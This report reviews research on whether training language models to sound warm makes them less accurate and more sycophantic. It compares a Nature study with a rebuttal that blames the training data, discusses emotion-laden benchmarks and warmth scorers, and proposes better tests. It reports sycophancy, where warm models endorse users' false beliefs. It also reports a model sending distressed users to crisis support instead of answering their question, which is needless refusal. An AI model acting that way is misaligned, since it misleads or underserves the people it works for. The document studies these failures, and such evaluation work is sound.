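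If tone and accuracy are linked, scoring them separately will miss the harm that improving one does to the other. An upset person who needs a fact needs a reply that is both warm and correct, and separate scores don't show how often a model gives one. Suppose raters find 80% of a model's replies warm, and a knowledge test marks 80% of its answers correct. The share of replies that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the mistakes are in warm replies.

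### Five models and their warmer versions

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher compared five models with warmer versions of themselves. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. Then they fine-tuned each model on the rewrites, training it further to write in the same way.

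To measure warmth, they used a score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small early language model, to estimate how probable a text is after different openings:

warmth = log [P(text after "My friend said") / P(text after "The stranger said")].

The full version also uses other relationships, including warm ones such as mentor and lover and cold ones such as examiner and enemy. Scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer than the original models'.

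Both versions of each model then answered questions from four test sets: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers. On a sample of them, its marks matched those of two of the researchers 90% and 86% of the time, respectively.

The warm models made more errors on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points. It rose to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, with a remark such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and fell to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness didn't change it significantly.

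When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models' on the same questions. Most of that gap isn't sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was also 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief. The false belief added about 3.4 points to the gap.

### Where "10 to 30" comes from

The abstract of the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives the increase in errors as "+10 to +30 percentage points", which doesn't match an average of 7.43 points. The range makes more sense as a description of the worst results for particular models and ways of asking, which the preprint lists separately.

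| Extra errors by the warm version (percentage points) | Plain question | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The preprint also covers anger, happiness, closeness, status and the stakes of the answer. The increase was at least 10 points in 32 of the listed combinations, about a third, and 28 of those 32 involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's largest listed increase was 8.1 points.

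The average effect of sadness also does not hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap considerably in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

In the press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) stated the figure differently, writing that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". For a model that gets 20% of answers wrong, that would mean an error rate of 22% to 26%, whereas an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points would mean 30% to 50%. The average relative increase across the four tests was about 60%, because some of the original error rates were very low.

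### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks. The first tested whether the warm models had become less capable or less safe in general. They scored about as well as the original models on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have concluded that four of the five models were unharmed.

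The second check adjusted for reply length, because warm replies were shorter than the original ones (734 characters on average, compared with 877) and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. The adjustment reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The third comparison is the most informative. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a "cold" style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewrite would probably have carried over into the cold replies, so they are unlikely to explain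 the difference between the warm and cold models. The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o because its cold version needed a lower learning rate, so each training step changed it less.

Finally, the researchers left the models unchanged and instructed them to be warm. They describe the effect as similar but weaker and less consistent. In the preprint's results, the instruction made Qwen-32B less accurate in every listed condition, by 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. But it made Llama-70B slightly more accurate in 15 of 18 conditions, so the researchers' description doesn't fit that model well.

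### A reply that blames the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that all of these checks lacked. They trained a model on the same conversations with the replies left unchanged. They suspected *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. Long, casual ChatGPT conversations don't look much like exam questions, so training on them might make a model worse at exams whatever their tone.

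They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three small models of about 8 billion parameters each (the values that training adjusts). They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The results below are changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1, given first for the version trained on the original replies and then for the version trained on the warm rewrites.

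| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.02 / −0.06 | −0.05 / −0.09 | −0.14 / −0.05 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.09 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.06 | −0.03 / −0.02 |
| MedQA | −0.02 / −0.03 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.10 / −0.09 |
| MASK (honesty) | −0.16 / −0.08 | +0.32 / +0.34 | −0.26 / −0.11 |

MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise presents as true, for example when a user asks for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Even when the training replies kept their original tone, every score fell except Qwen's on MASK. On average, the warm versions did no worse than the others. DeepSeek's GSM8K score fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies, more than it fell with the warm ones.

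The control is imperfect because one version learned from ChatGPT's original replies and the other from rewrites, and the rewriting may have improved the replies in ways other than warmth. Still, the result shows that a drop in accuracy after warmth training isn't necessarily caused by warmth.

Next, Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every reply warmly. In the other, called adaptive, the tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. Most scores changed much less than they had with the ChatGPT conversations. On Llama, the adaptive version reduced sycophancy, although the model still sided with the user about 90% of the time.

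Shi and colleagues conclude that matching the data to the task prevents most of the damage. That may be right, but the task-matched dataset was also less than a third the size of the earlier one, which left the models less opportunity to forget. The models also ended up less warm. On a 5-point scale, an LLM judge's empathy rating for Llama rose by 0.81 after training on the warm ChatGPT conversations but by only 0.14 after training on the task-matched ones. DeepSeek's rating rose by 0.94 and 0.09 respectively, and Qwen's fell by 0.39 after the task-matched training. If making a model warmer causes damage, a model that hardly became warmer would be expected to show less of it.

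Uniform warmth still lowered the MASK honesty score in all three task-matched models, by 0.23 for Llama, 0.09 for Qwen and 0.13 for DeepSeek. The adaptive versions scored higher than the uniformly warm ones in all three, by 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07. This comparison is the reply's best evidence about tone, because both versions used the same prompts, with replies written by GPT-4o. With only 125 questions, the smaller falls could be partly due to chance. MASK scores also vary a good deal for other reasons, and in the ChatGPT conversations they were slightly higher for the warm versions. Even so, matching the data to the task evidently didn't make uniform warmth harmless.

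### Why the two studies disagree

Of the two controls, the cold models didn't show the same damage as the warm ones when the models were larger, so at that size the damage doesn't come from rewriting replies in just any new style. Small models trained on the original replies were also damaged, so the conversations did some damage by themselves.

Both findings can be true. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, and about five times as much training once Ibrahim and colleagues' two passes through their data are counted. They also used twice the learning rate for the open models. More training on mismatched data should cause more forgetting, especially in a small model. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in both studies, was also the one whose MMLU score fell in the *Nature* paper, and it had no cold version. Distribution shift could explain a good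 part of its loss of accuracy. It is a poor explanation for the losses in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, because their cold versions trained on the same conversations with the same settings and mostly kept their accuracy.

The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text. In the *Nature* paper, warm models lost accuracy in free text but mostly kept it on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so Shi and colleagues may have used a format in which the problem rarely appears. Their sycophancy test also left little room for warmth training to make the models worse. On its opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, the original models already sided with the user about 95% of the time.

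Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions are harder to reconcile with their paper's title, because an instruction involves no training data and so distribution shift can't explain the results. Instructing Llama to be warm in every reply lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.58 on TruthfulQA and from 0.43 to 0.22 on a test of medical reasoning. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.01 on TruthfulQA and by 0.11 on TriviaQA, though some of the TriviaQA drop may come from strict marking, which penalises paraphrases. Llama did better at mathematics with the instruction, so the effect depends on the model and the task.

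Llama scored 0.80 on TruthfulQA when instructed to put accuracy first and warmth second, up from 0.74 when instructed to answer plainly. Its empathy rating also rose, from 3.47 to 3.78. Warmth and accuracy can therefore improve together, at least when the developer asks for both.

Training can apparently make a model warmer without making it less safe. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary warmth training weakened safety, while its own method made four models both warmer and safer. Separating warmth from sycophancy in a model that is already trained looks harder. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activations to reduce sycophancy also made its replies less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap they had measured between the two qualities.

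On balance, the evidence supports the claim in the *Nature* paper's title that warmth training *can* reduce accuracy. The size of the effect is much less certain, and some of it in small models is probably due to the data. The reply is right that models can be made warmer without losing accuracy, but its results don't fully support its claim that distribution shift, rather than warmth, is the root cause.

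### Factual questions with feelings attached

Shi and colleagues also built a benchmark called EMOFACT to measure how emotion affects accuracy. They took 1,664 questions from ten test sets and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each, making eight versions of every question and 13,312 in all. In one, a problem about typing speeds ends with "I feel lost in a dark void". The correct answer stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the added sentence.

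Accuracy fell most on medical reasoning, where it dropped in five of the six models tested. The original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Nearly all of this loss occurred when the emotional sentence came after the question. Accuracy was 17% in that position, compared with 42% when the sentence came before the question. An evaluator who tested only one position could easily have missed or exaggerated the problem.

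Honesty scores on MASK rose in all six models when prompts were more emotional. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional language makes models respond more carefully. But the higher scores may partly reflect distraction. Many MASK prompts ask for something false, such as a hoax article, and a model that responds to the user's distress instead of writing it avoids contradicting itself.

EMOFACT doesn't settle whether warmth training makes models worse at answering sad users. Shi and colleagues ran it on two original models and their task-matched versions, but not on the models trained with warm ChatGPT conversations, which are the closest to Ibrahim and colleagues' models. The benchmark also has no version with a false belief, and its published results cover accuracy but not whether the replies suited the emotion.

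### Scoring the warmth

A joint test also needs a trustworthy score for tone. Shi and colleagues trained four small models on about 45,000 rated texts to score empathy, and compared them with LLM judges and SocioT Warmth. People rated the empathy of individual replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked how often each scorer ranked a pair of replies in the same order as the median human ratings. Each pair matched an empathetic reply with either a colder one of similar length and content or a short, neutral answer.

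| Scorer | Agreement with people, similar replies | Agreement with people, empathetic or short neutral reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer, five levels | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Trained scorer, continuous | 58.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% |

Averaged over both kinds of pair, the best trained scorer got 78% and Gemini just under 80%, but no scorer got much above 60% on the pairs of similar replies, although near-ties counted as errors. These tools can reliably tell a sympathetic reply from a terse one, but they aren't reliable enough to choose between two decent replies that differ slightly in tone.

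SocioT Warmth usually gave the short neutral answer a higher score, perhaps because it rates short texts as warmer. The warm models in the *Nature* paper wrote shorter replies, so some of their rise in measured warmth may come from length. The human ratings are better evidence that those models actually sounded warmer.

### What a test of tone should include

At a minimum, a test of tone should ask the same factual question neutrally, with emotion, and with a false belief attached. Suppose the nervous speaker from the start of this report is giving a talk on the French Revolution and asks when the Bastille was stormed. One version asks only for the year. Another adds that they are panicking about tomorrow, and a third instead adds that they think it was 1799. A fourth should combine the panic and the mistake, because the warm models' disadvantage was largest, at 12.1 points on average, when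 users expressed both an emotion and a false belief. A version in which the user correctly says 1789 would also help, since a model that contradicted everyone would do well on the false beliefs.

Evaluators should let the model answer in its own words and score each reply for both accuracy and tone. They should publish the share of replies that are both correct and suited to the person in tone, along with the separate accuracy and tone scores. The standard for tone has to change with the question, because a warmth score alone would also reward sympathy for someone who only wanted to know a date.

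The test has to be fairly large. With 500 questions and an error rate of about 20%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points, or somewhat less if the evaluator compares them question by question. A margin that wide could hide an effect as small as the 3.4 points that false beliefs added in the *Nature* paper.

If the developer changed the tone by training, the test also needs two comparison models trained on the same conversations, one with the original replies and one with neutral rewrites. The first shows the effect of training on those conversations, and the second shows the effect of rewriting the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues had only something like the second, and Shi and colleagues had only the first. Running both comparisons on the same large and small models, with free-text answers, would settle most of the disagreement between the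 two studies.
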